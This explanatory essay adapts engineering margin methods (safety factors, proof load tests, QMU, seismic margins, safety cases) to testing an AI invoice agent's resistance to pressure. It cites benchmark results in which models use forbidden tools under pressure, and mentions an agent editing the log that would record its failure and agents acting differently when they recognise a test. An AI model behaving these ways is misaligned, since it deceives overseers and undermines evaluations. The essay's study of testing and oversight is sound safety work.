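M and $S_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sample. T follows Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails when n is small. For ten observations, T has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling below −4.30. The square root is 1.05, and multiplying the two means the engineer has to go 4.51 sample standard deviations below the sample mean.

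BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode, gives the same figure in a table for engineers who base a design on tests. The figure is 3.44 with 30 tests and 11.40 with four. For three tests or fewer, the table gives no value unless the engineer already knows the coefficient of variation (V). Knowing V reduces the figure for ten tests from 4.51 to 3.23, which is more than a few extra tests would reduce it. BSI therefore often prefers a cautious upper estimate of V from earlier work to one calculated from a small sample.

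Suppose the team in the invoice example has measured both the pressure and the breaking point in ten sessions, and the scatter in their ratio matches the base case. The margin for one failure in 740 rises from 2.37 to 3.4, which seems tolerable. For one failure in a million, the team has to go 11.2 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4.75, and the margin rises from 3.9 to 25. Verderaime writes that reliability predictions become useless when samples are small. Using rough estimates of the errors in his own example, he suggests that an engineer who has to guarantee one failure in 10,000 should design for between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

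A software team can run its agent thousands of times, but running it 1,000 times in each of ten situations still gives only ten observations of how situations differ. The team also can't easily reuse a value of V from earlier work, because a new version of the model may vary differently from the old one.

### A bound that needs no curve

The margins in the table also depend on how the team numbers its pressure scale, since squaring every score would square every margin. The two-part bound on the failure rate does not depend on the numbering and needs no assumption about the shape of the curves.

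In every failure, either the pressure is above the test level t or the agent's breaking point is at most t, so

$$P_f\le P(S>t)+P(R\le t)$$

This argument doesn't use independence, so the bound holds for any correlation between load and strength.

To reach a target of one failure in 1,000 sessions, the team can allot half of that failure rate to each term. It tests the agent at the pressure that one session in 2,000 exceeds. By the rule of three, about 6,000 independent trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the agent's failure rate at that pressure is below one in 2,000. For a target of one failure in a million sessions, the team tests at the pressure that one session in 2 million exceeds and needs about 6 million trials without a failure.

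Each trial should start from a real session chosen at random, with the pressure raised to t and nothing else changed. An agent must be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One that just meets the target, failing on average once in 2,000 trials at t, has only a 5 percent chance of completing 6,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it must fail no more than about once in 57,000. A plan that allows one failure needs about 9,500 trials. In *PropensityBench*, even the strongest models of 2025 failed in at least 2 percent of scenarios before the first pressure message, so they would probably have failed such a test within the first 200 trials.

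If logged sessions are easier to obtain than trials, the team can split the allowance unequally, with one session in 10,000 for the load and nine in 10,000 for the strength. It then needs only about 3,300 clean trials, but it must run them at a higher pressure, which the agent may find harder to withstand.

The bound is conservative. If the base-case distributions were correct, a team relying on the bound would need a margin of about 3.5 to show a failure rate of one in 740, while the formula gives 2.37. The extra margin seems modest for an agent whose distributions nobody knows.

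### What the bound still assumes

The first of the three remaining assumptions is that the tests represent real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another because they use it differently, and that a test set may not resemble the inputs a model will receive. The draft of the new Eurocode, NSAI's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), notes that structural test specimens usually don't fully represent reality either, and tells engineers to draw on prior knowledge where they have it. It also treats test results as valid only for the specifications and loads that the tests covered. For the invoice agent, that rules out relying on 6,000 trials based on the same 20 invented suppliers.

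The second assumption is that failure never becomes rarer as pressure rises, and the evidence on that is mixed. Higher-numbered steps in a published test also do not necessarily apply more pressure. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues write only that later messages "generally" apply more pressure, and testers can reprogram the sequence, for example into a sawtooth.

A team can weaken this assumption by testing at several levels up to t, with 6,000 clean trials at each. The confidence stays at 95 percent, because if the agent fails too often at any of those levels, the trials there have at least a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Five levels would take 30,000 trials, and the team would still have to assume that the agent doesn't fail more often at the untested levels in between.

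The third assumption is that the team knows which pressure one session in 2,000 exceeds. The team can estimate this value conservatively from its logs without fitting a curve. If it scores 6,000 randomly chosen sessions and sets t at the highest pressure among them, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than one future session in 2,000 will exceed t. To be 95 percent confident in both halves of the bound together, it needs about 7,400 logged sessions and 7,400 clean trials. For a target of one in a million, it needs a thousand times as many of each. The method works only if the scores are accurate and future sessions resemble past ones.

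### Proof-loading a bridge

The bound works much like a proof load test, in which engineers put a load well above ordinary traffic on an existing bridge and check whether it holds without signs of distress. De Vries and colleagues describe a simple version in which the engineer assumes that the bridge is only just strong enough to have carried its own weight and the test load. The remaining risk is that traffic will one day exceed the test load, so the engineer needs to know only the distribution of traffic loads and how uncertain the load calculations are.

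A successful proof test almost eliminates the second term of the bound. Before the test, the bridge might have been one of the weak ones in its class. Afterwards, the engineer can cut off the lower tail of its strength distribution, though not quite sharply, because nobody knows exactly how much force the test load put on each part. The result applies only to that bridge. Verderaime likewise writes that one test of an aerospace structure verifies the margin of "this particular article".

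An agent that passes a test once may fail it on the next run. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each of a set of safety prompts on a model 100 times. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model in principle always picks its most likely next word, 5.5 percent of the answers counted as failures, and at a temperature of 1, 7.6 percent did. These rates are averages, so some prompts may fail nearly always and others never. A prompt that fails in 5.5 percent of its runs still has an 84 percent chance of passing three in a row, and Broadwater notes that safety benchmarks typically use three runs or fewer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats consistency across runs as a separate dimension of reliability.

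The second term of the bound therefore shrinks only gradually for an agent. One successful test can show that a bridge can carry the load, but it takes 6,000 successful tests of the agent to support a claim of one failure in 2,000 runs, and even those would not show that its breaking point is above t in every run.

Repeated runs may still show that an agent is near its limit when a single pass doesn't. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), two AI agents carried out each other's plans for data-analysis tasks. The agent following plans far within its ability got different outcomes in its two runs on 2 of 58 portions of the data. The other agent, following plans near the limit of its ability, got different outcomes on 11 of 58. The experiment measured competence, not misconduct, but if resistance to pressure behaves in the same way, an agent whose results vary between runs at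 some pressure is probably close to its limit there.

Bridge engineers already use warning signs of this kind. De Vries and colleagues measure strains or crack widths while they raise the load in steps, and compare them with the same measurements on similar beams loaded to failure in a laboratory. In one of their two case studies, a hypothetical concrete slab bridge, the comparison uses five such beams. The extra information justified lowering the test load by 20 percent in one case study and 25 percent in the other. To lower t in the same way, an AI team would first need to establish how disagreement between runs changes as an agent approaches its breaking point.

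### What is cheaper for software, and what is not

Proof loading a bridge takes heavy equipment and puts the bridge and the people on site at risk. An agent in an isolated test environment can fail without damage, and the team can restart it from the same weights with no memory of the last run. A message that threatens to stop all deliveries takes no more effort to send than a polite reminder. The team can also run thousands of copies at once, and it may already have most of its load data in its logs.

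Judging the results can take much more work than producing them. Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at a temperature of zero but only 20 times at the highest setting in the main comparison, partly to limit the work of judging the answers. If a person needed five minutes to read each invoice session, 6,000 trials would take 500 hours and 6 million would take 500,000 hours. For the unsigned payment, software can check the bank's records instead. An edited log is harder to detect, because the agent may have changed the record that would show the failure.

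Even with automatic checks at $1 a session, the one-in-1,000 test costs $6,000 and the one-in-a-million test costs $6 million. The company has to pay for testing again for every new version of the model and whenever a change in its business brings sessions that the old tests didn't represent. Unlike a bridge engineer, the company also has to build test environments realistic enough that the agent doesn't treat them as tests.

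## How do other fields set margins when they cannot state probabilities?

Both the reliability formula and the simpler bound require a team to know how often real sessions bring high pressure. A company that has just given its agent new powers may have no way to find out. Engineers often lack such figures too, and many still rely on plain safety factors. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers decide which dangers to deal with first and estimate how much a safety measure achieves. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. They therefore consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

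### What a safety factor protects against

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists what engineers expect a safety factor to cover: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions, but errors of theory and design are much harder to describe this way. Hansson points out that a calculation can hardly correct accurately for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

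Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An economic analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

A safety factor is one of four common practices in his account. Designers also remove hazards, design systems to shut down when something fails, and place several independent barriers in the way of an accident. For the invoice agent, this could mean taking away its power to send payments, halting it when the payment system stops responding, and having both the bank's software and a person check for the manager's signature. A company can do all of this even if it can't justify a particular margin.

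Advocates of probabilistic design reply that a safety factor without a failure probability hides its assumptions. Freudenthal wrote that a single value of the factor has no engineering significance except to locate the middle of a distribution, and that the probability of failure should replace it. The two roofs with the same factor but very different risks support his view. Vrouwenvelder writes that a Bayesian reliability analysis should, in principle, account for all the uncertainties, though he notes that engineers still add other safeguards, such as designing for robustness. Experience alone also may not reveal that a factor is needlessly large. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much strength they have in reserve.

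Thorburn and MacArthur, two practising engineers, think that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the greatest danger to the public, which is gross errors in design or construction. Their criticism applies to both camps.

Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, tries to reconcile the two approaches by deriving the safety factor from a required reliability. The result depends heavily on the exact shapes of the distributions, so he also looks for factors that don't require knowing them, for example by using inequalities such as Chebyshev's that hold for any shape. The resulting margins can be much larger. In the worked example with steel and floor loads, if the team knows only the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of strength over load, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality raises the margin for one failure in 740 from 2.37 to about 2,500.

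Elishakoff's other method, convex modelling, needs no probabilities, but someone has to set the range within which each quantity can vary. The engineer then designs for the worst combination. If the load may be up to 50 percent higher than estimated and the strength up to 20 percent lower, the estimated strength must be at least 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, times the estimated load.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

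The United States began a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, so its laboratories cannot test a complete weapon when they assess each year whether the ageing warheads would work. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, two laboratories began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) in 2001. Experts list the critical steps at which a weapon could fail. For each step, they estimate the margin, M, and its uncertainty, U, and check that M is sufficiently larger than U.

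Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explain the idea with a car engine. A spark above a certain energy ignites the fuel and a weaker one doesn't, so the designer needs to know how far the normal spark is above that threshold and how much weaker than normal it might be. A later review, the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, describes the simplest form of the rule:

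$$M=V-T,\qquad U=U_1+U_2,\qquad \frac{M}{U}>1$$

V is the best estimate of the performance and T is the best estimate of the threshold. U₁ is how far the true performance might fall below V, and U₂ is how far the true threshold might lie above T. If the margin M = V − T is greater than the total uncertainty U = U₁ + U₂, the lowest credible performance still exceeds the highest credible threshold.

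For the invoice agent, suppose the logs suggest that one session in 2,000 has a pressure above 20, and tests suggest that the agent fails less than once in 2,000 runs at any pressure up to 35. The margin M is then 15. The experts think that the true load could be 4 higher and the true strength 5 lower, so U is 9 and M/U is 1.7. In the worst credible case, the load is 24 and the agent still withstands a pressure of 30.

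Then one expert points out that the forbidden tool had an alarming name in the tests but has an ordinary one in the company's software. She thinks the true strength could be 12 lower, not 5. U rises to 16, M/U falls to 0.94, and the agent no longer passes. The result changed because of her new opinion of the old tests, not because of any new tests or logs.

The rule has an advantage when the numbers on the pressure scale are arbitrary. Any renumbering that keeps the order leaves 30 above 24, so it can't change whether the agent passes. The size of the ratio does depend on the numbering, so passing with 1.7 rather than 1.2 means little. The advantage holds only if the experts add the two uncertainties. If they instead take the square root of the sum of the squares, which Eardley and colleagues call customary for independent errors, the original U falls from 9 to 6.4 and the ratio rises from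 1.7 to 2.3.

The ratio needed for a given reliability depends on the distribution of the errors. If U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 3 leaves a failure chance of one in 740. Eardley and colleagues warn that heavy tails require a much larger ratio, and mention the Lorentzian distribution as an example. If U is the half-width of a Lorentzian, a ratio of 3 leaves a failure chance of one in ten, and one in 740 requires a ratio of about 236. (Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, so their ratios are lower by one.)

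The laboratories had trouble agreeing on U. A 2003 paper by their weapons directors required margins to exceed uncertainty "significantly", but GAO found it never defined the word. The two laboratories combined uncertainties in different ways, and officials at Livermore said their approach had limited scientific support. Officials at Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio, partly because their customers might think the method was more formal than it was. The National Academies found no universal agreement on whether U meant one standard deviation or two, and concluded that the method would rely on expert judgment for the foreseeable future. These reviews are about two decades old, and the laboratories may have since settled some of these questions.

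Eardley and colleagues propose checking the experts by having a historian count how many of the nearly 1,200 nuclear tests the United States had carried out surprised the people who planned them. They put the number at about 24, or 2 percent, based on informal conversations. They contrast this with NASA's claim that the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash was one in 100,000, when the actual rate was between one and two in 100.

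An AI developer could start a similar record by having its experts predict the failure rate before each pressure test. OpenAI has compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with later results, but no developer seems to have published such a record for tests under rising pressure. The record would have to cover several generations of models to show whether experts who understood one model also understand its successor.

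A single U can also hide the difference between variation among devices and doubt about whether the devices work at all. The National Academies compare two invented sets of devices. In one, manufacturing varies and 90 percent of the devices work. In the other, the devices are practically identical, and the experts are 90 percent confident that they all work. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent in the first set, but leaves it at 90 percent in the second, because identical devices would work or fail together. Copies of the invoice agent are more like the identical devices, so a second copy may be a poor check on the first. The experts should therefore report separately how much the agent varies from run to run and how unsure they are about the agent itself.

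### The factor of 100

To find a safe daily dose for people, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that caused no observable harm in laboratory animals and divide it by 100, instead of asking experts for a new uncertainty estimate each time. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the number to two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who set it arbitrarily. Toxicologists later split it into two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people.

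*Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* calculates a safe dose for a flame retardant. It starts from a dose of 25.6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, which the researchers had already converted from animals to people. Because the conversion covers part of the difference between species, they use a factor of about 3 for the rest. They keep the full 10 for differences among people and apply another factor of about 3. Toxicologists treat each 3 as the square root of 10, so the three factors multiply to 100. Dividing the starting dose by 100 gives a safe dose of about 0.26 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 18 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

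Researchers have looked for evidence to support the factor of 100, but its long use has also influenced their conclusions. In the 1990s, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each of its two factors of ten into one part for how the body absorbs and breaks down a substance and another for how sensitive its tissues are. For differences among people, the evidence for the first part came from seven compounds, mostly medicines. According to Martin and colleagues, Renwick chose values that kept the total at 100, which spared regulators "a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

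Nobody can say how much protection the factor gives. Martin and colleagues write that people generally accept an extra risk of harm between one in a million and one in 100,000, but that it is impossible to tell whether the resulting doses keep the risk that low. The starting dose also depends on the quality of the experiment. A study with few animals can easily miss an effect and so give a higher "harmless" dose. Some of these doses have turned out to correspond to effects as large as 25 percent.

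An AI test can reward poor data in the same way. Suppose an agent fails in 1 percent of runs at a pressure of 30. A team that runs it 50 times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures and reporting that the agent withstands 30, while a team that runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to see a failure. Toxicologists can avoid this problem by starting from the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose, which is the dose that causes a chosen level of response. A small experiment then gives a lower starting dose, so researchers have a reason to run a larger experiment. An AI team could similarly start from the lowest pressure at which its data are compatible with a 1 percent failure rate.

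Dividing that pressure by 100 would make no sense, because pressure scores, unlike doses, have no real units. The company could instead divide the failure rate it can accept by 100. If it can accept one failure in 10,000 sessions, tests would have to show fewer than one in a million, which by the rule of three takes about three million sessions without a failure.

The factor should then reflect how much worse agents behave in use than in tests. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a document from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a default factor as one large enough to cover a chosen share of chemicals. If toxicologists are unsure how chemicals vary, they need a larger factor to cover the same share. To set a factor this way, an AI developer would need failure rates for many models, both in tests and in use under similar pressure. Nobody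 seems to have published such data. In *PropensityBench*, before the first pressure message, the harmless tool names raised failures about sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4 and eightfold for o3. A factor of ten would have covered both increases, but they come from only two models and one kind of difference between a test and real use.

Even in toxicology, how to set margins remains an open question. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) keeps the default factor of 100 for European food safety because so many countries use it that changing it would need international agreement. It also recommends that an international expert group re-examine the factor's basis and that researchers investigate probabilistic approaches. When reliable data exist for a particular substance, assessors should use them instead of the default.

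### The earthquake a plant can withstand

Nuclear engineers in the United States developed seismic margin assessment in the 1980s, partly because experts disagreed widely about how often strong earthquakes occur in the east of the country. The method makes no use of that frequency. Engineers choose an earthquake stronger than the one the plant was designed for, list the equipment needed to shut the reactor down and keep it cool, and find the shaking that each item can withstand with high confidence. By convention, this is the level at which they are 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below 5 percent. For a lognormal fragility curve, it is

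$$A=m\,e^{-1.65(\zeta_R+\zeta_U)}$$

where m is the best estimate of the shaking at which the item fails half the time, ζ_R measures the random variation between earthquakes, and ζ_U measures the engineers' doubt about m. Suppose a pump has an m of 0.9 g (0.9 times the acceleration of gravity), a ζ_R of 0.25 and a ζ_U of 0.35. The engineers then credit it with about 0.33 g, little more than a third of the best estimate.

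If the reactor needs both the pump and a water tank with a level of 0.22 g, the pair gets the lower figure, 0.22 g. If a separate cooling system could do the same job up to 0.28 g, the plant as a whole gets 0.28 g.

The result cannot be converted into a failure rate without the frequency of earthquakes. The weakest-item rule also does not account for the number of items. If ten items each had a 5 percent chance of failing at the same shaking, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failing would be about 40 percent. Engineers also often have to set ζ_U by judgment, as the weapons experts do with U.

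An AI team could do a basic version of this assessment with only 59 independent runs at a given pressure level. If the agent never fails, the team can be 95 percent confident that the agent's failure rate at that level is below 5 percent. No developer seems to report a pressure level at which its agent passed such a test. In *PropensityBench*, even o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had already exceeded the 5 percent limit by the first of the twelve messages.

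The nuclear criterion is also far too lenient for an agent in wide use. If an earthquake of the chosen strength comes once in 10,000 years, a 5 percent chance of failure means one failure in 200,000 years. If one agent session in 10,000 reaches the tested pressure, 100 sessions in a million will reach it, and a 5 percent failure rate means five unsigned payments, not counting failures at lower pressure. An AI developer could keep the method and choose a stricter percentage, but would need many more runs.

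### How wrong may the estimate be?

Info-gap analysis measures how far the truth could differ from a best estimate before a design no longer meets its requirement. Yakov Ben-Haim, who had worked with Elishakoff on convex modelling, developed it for cases of severe uncertainty. The analyst finds the worst value within a distance h of the estimate, and increases h until the design fails its requirement at that value. The design's robustness is the largest h at which it still meets the requirement.

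Suppose the company requires no more than one failure in 1,000 sessions. Agent A fails in 10 percent of high-pressure sessions and practically never in others. The company estimates that 0.2 percent of its sessions bring high pressure, which gives a failure rate of one in 5,000. If the true share may be up to (1 + h) times the estimate, the requirement is

$$0.10\times0.002\,(1+h)\le0.001\quad\Rightarrow\quad h\le4$$

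The company's estimate can therefore be too low by up to a factor of five. If the 10 percent failure rate may also be wrong by as large a factor as the estimate, the two errors multiply, so each can be at most the square root of five, or about 2.2.

Agent B fails once in 2,500 sessions regardless of pressure, so it meets the requirement however common high-pressure sessions are. If the company's estimates are right, agent A is better, because its expected failure rate is half of B's. But if high-pressure sessions are more than twice as common as the company thinks, B is better. A company with little confidence in its estimate of the load could reasonably choose B.

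Info-gap analysis doesn't show how wrong the estimate is likely to be. A fivefold allowance is reassuring if such estimates are usually within a factor of two, but Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour were much less accurate than that. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects more generally that the analysis searches outward from the best estimate, although under severe uncertainty the truth may be far from it.

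Info-gap analysis requires the least from an AI developer of these procedures. It needs a requirement, a best estimate of each input and a formula that relates the inputs to the failure rate. A team can usually produce all three, at least roughly, but AI developers do not seem to publish such analyses. The analyses would be most useful if developers also published how far off their earlier estimates were.

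### From a margin to a safety case

None of these methods is enough by itself to justify using an agent. In several industries, developers gather their evidence into a structured argument called a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In a safety case for the invoice agent, developers might claim that unsigned payments will be acceptably rare, argue that this follows if the agent resists ordinary pressure and the bank's software catches most of the remaining attempts, and cite test results for both conditions. They could also include a margin-to-uncertainty ratio as evidence, along with the experts' reasons for their value of U.

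Recent proposals for AI safety cases address uncertainty, but none seems to use any of the four procedures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves, to the argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The method makes doubts about the evidence explicit, but confidence in a claim does not measure the distance to failure.

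*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares an AI system with the practice it would replace. In its example, officials evaluate tenders for which nobody knows the right answer, so the safety case compares a person working with an AI to two people working together. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percent lower with the AI. That difference amounts to less than one case, so it can't establish that the AI made decisions more consistent. The paper calls the difference "marginal risk", but it isn't a margin to failure. The comparison still resembles how structural engineers took existing buildings as their standard. If a company has records of its clerks' mistakes, it could check whether its agent sends unsigned payments more often than they do under the same pressure.

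Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, have a more basic objection to current safety cases for AI alignment. They write that these cases usually justify a finished model at release, mainly on the grounds that its developer tested it and found no serious problem. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

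This criticism applies to an alignment margin, which comes almost entirely from testing a finished model. A developer could respond by recording how each stage of training changed the model's fragility curve and by continuing to measure failures after release. But aircraft designers have well-tested theories of how a design decision affects a wing's strength. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a training decision affects the pressure at which a model will break a rule, so they are likely to depend more on testing the finished product than aircraft designers do.

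A company that buys a model has even less information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how a fictional robotics company might decide whether to use an AI coding agent. Such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model, on which it could build its own, but the paper reports that the leading developers do not currently make these available.

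They also want the person who approves the system to show that they understand the safety case, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and may let AI write the documents. The approver would have to explain the argument, predict what the system will do, and list what they do not understand and whether those gaps matter. For example, a manager who approved the invoice agent because of its ratio of 1.7 would have to explain why the experts settled on an uncertainty of 9 rather than 16. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

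## Is any finite margin defensible?

A manager may be able to explain why the experts settled on an uncertainty of 9 and still not know whether a pass justifies deploying the agent. Let t be the highest pressure at which the team tests the agent. Anyone who defends a finite margin has to claim that some number of clean runs at some t would justify deployment. A critic has to show that this is false however high t is, because a team that chose too low a t could raise it and test again.

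"Justify" here can mean that a pass is sufficient by itself, that it is sufficient only under certain conditions, or that it is useful evidence but never sufficient. An argument against one of these claims may not refute the others.

### When the calculation is wrong

Every failure rate in the engineers' method comes from a calculation that may be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let ε be the chance that the argument is flawed, p₁ the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, and p₂ the chance if it is flawed. The full probability of a catastrophe is

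$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_1+\varepsilon\,p_2$$

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the team's model of failure is wrong, and that the invoice agent would then fail in 10 percent of sessions. The second term is 0.01 × 0.10, or one in 1,000. The table combines this term with the failure rates calculated from the steel and floor loads.

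| Margin | Calculated failure rate | Failure rate including the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 110 |
| 2.37 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 430 |
| 3.9 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | below 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 |

Increasing the margin beyond about 4 achieves practically nothing. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument can lower the estimate when the probability is moderate, but when the argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other value is higher, so doubt will usually raise the estimate.

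A 1 percent chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety argument for RHIC, an American particle collider, which put the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would leave a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but surviving observers would see the same evidence even in a universe where such disasters happen. The corrected argument gave an even lower risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain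 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of a later collider, spoke of much lower probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation, and any of the three could make the agent's margin wrong. Misconduct may not depend on pressure in the way the team believes, the fitted curve may have too thin a tail, or a bug in the scoring software may give a desperate session a 10 instead of a 40. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that reaching 95 percent confidence in one small fragment of a safety case required 99.3 percent confidence in each of seven components. If the team's doubt about its model is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the agent's lowest possible failure rate rises to one in 200.

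This floor is less rigid than the table suggests, because the 10 percent failure rate may itself depend on the margin. If the team's only mistake is overlooking that pressure has a Pareto tail with an index of 2, doubling an already large margin still cuts failures to about a quarter. The team can also look for its mistake by having people check every payment in the first 100 real sessions. An agent that fails in 10 percent of sessions has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing them all without a failure. A floor of one in 1,000 is therefore most convincing for errors that early use would not reveal, and for failures so serious that even one is unacceptable.

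### The wrong grade of steel

Structural engineers have long dealt with mistakes that safety factors don't account for. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* defines a gross error as an event that changes which model applies, rather than an extreme value in the tail of the usual model. In its example, a steel structure has a failure probability of 0.0013, which rises to 0.16 if the builder uses a weaker grade of steel by mistake. If this happened to one structure in 100, that structure would account for more expected failures than the other 99 combined.

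Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) report in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* that many studies attribute between 60 and 90 percent of structural failures to human error. They quote an earlier verdict that safety factors are "essentially ineffective" against most of these failures. They also criticise investigations that stop at "human error", because the error may have an underlying cause, such as a budget too small to pay for design checks.

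A large enough safety factor could save a building with the wrong steel, but that is an expensive solution. In another example from *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, gross errors affect 5 percent of structures. A designer who ignores them when choosing the strength has an expected total cost at most 15 percent higher than one who allows for them. The chapter therefore recommends spending relatively more on control, inspection and checking.

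A company could make a comparable mistake by deploying a different version of the agent from the one it tested, or by giving the agent an administrator's password. Raising t would not help with either mistake, but a separate check in the bank's software might. If the software misses one unsigned payment in 100, for reasons unrelated to the flaw in the team's model, the floor falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Ord and colleagues make the same point about arguments. A second independent argument reduces the remaining doubt but never removes it. The study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider that Mangano co-wrote gave three reasons to think them harmless, each of which would matter only if the previous ones failed.

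The safeguards have to be independent, and many of those used in training may not be. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail. The three techniques that are easiest to apply to today's models (feedback from people, feedback from other AI systems, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one) share five of the seven. These judgments are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory, but they suggest that adding a second kind of training may help less than adding a check outside the model. Even the bank's software is independent only as long as the agent can't change the software's settings.

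### Pressure without a limit

The lack of an upper limit on pressure doesn't by itself rule out a finite margin, even though it means no test can cover every level. For any fixed distribution of loads, the chance that a session's load exceeds a level t falls towards zero as t rises, so some finite t meets any target probability above zero. The lack of a limit is a more serious objection when the distribution isn't fixed, either because an adversary keeps looking for pressure above t or because the agent's own delays keep adding to its load.

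A company can respond by limiting the load. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that upper limits on loads are hard to identify in practice, then gives the example of a column supporting six floors, each with a device that keeps its load from exceeding a set maximum. If each floor is at its maximum 1 percent of the time and the floors vary independently, the chance that all six reach it together within 50 years is about one in a million, so designing the column for that combination would be wasteful.

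An AI company can build such devices more easily than an architect can, by limiting the size of each payment, the length of each task and the number of messages a supplier may send. But the pressures on an invoice agent, such as deadlines, absences and threats, tend to coincide at the end of a quarter, so the company should test all the maximum values together. Limits on time and money can also add pressure by leaving the agent with the same work and less capacity. When the agent reaches any limit, the session should end and the work should pass to a person.

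No device can limit how frightening a sentence is, so some of these measures limit the damage instead of the pressure. In a forum discussion of AI safety engineering, Anton Troynikov suggests capping physical quantities such as computing power and electricity, and installing a switch that can cut power to a data centre and is isolated from any network. Engineers can analyse the switch with ordinary reliability methods even if they don't understand the AI system. However, someone still has to notice the problem in time, and the switch won't help if the system is already running somewhere else.

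### Harm without a limit

Van Dantzig's formula has no finite solution if the damage from a failure is infinite, and some critics think the possible harm from advanced AI is close to infinite. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) gives the view of a former ExxonMobil engineer now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. The engineer very roughly estimates that well-run refineries routinely accept a yearly chance of up to one in 10,000 that any single hazard kills someone. Mature industries demand far more assurance when thousands of people could die, and they don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence.

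The engineer's comparison for human extinction is a risk limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime project to build an atomic bomb. Some of his colleagues feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million.

Compton's limit becomes very strict once we allow for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability of catastrophe given a wrong argument can be at most three in 10,000. A pressure test can hardly establish this, because the figure applies only when the reasoning from the tests has failed. Ord and colleagues found the same difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider. Even if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have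 to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for such a low figure without further argument.

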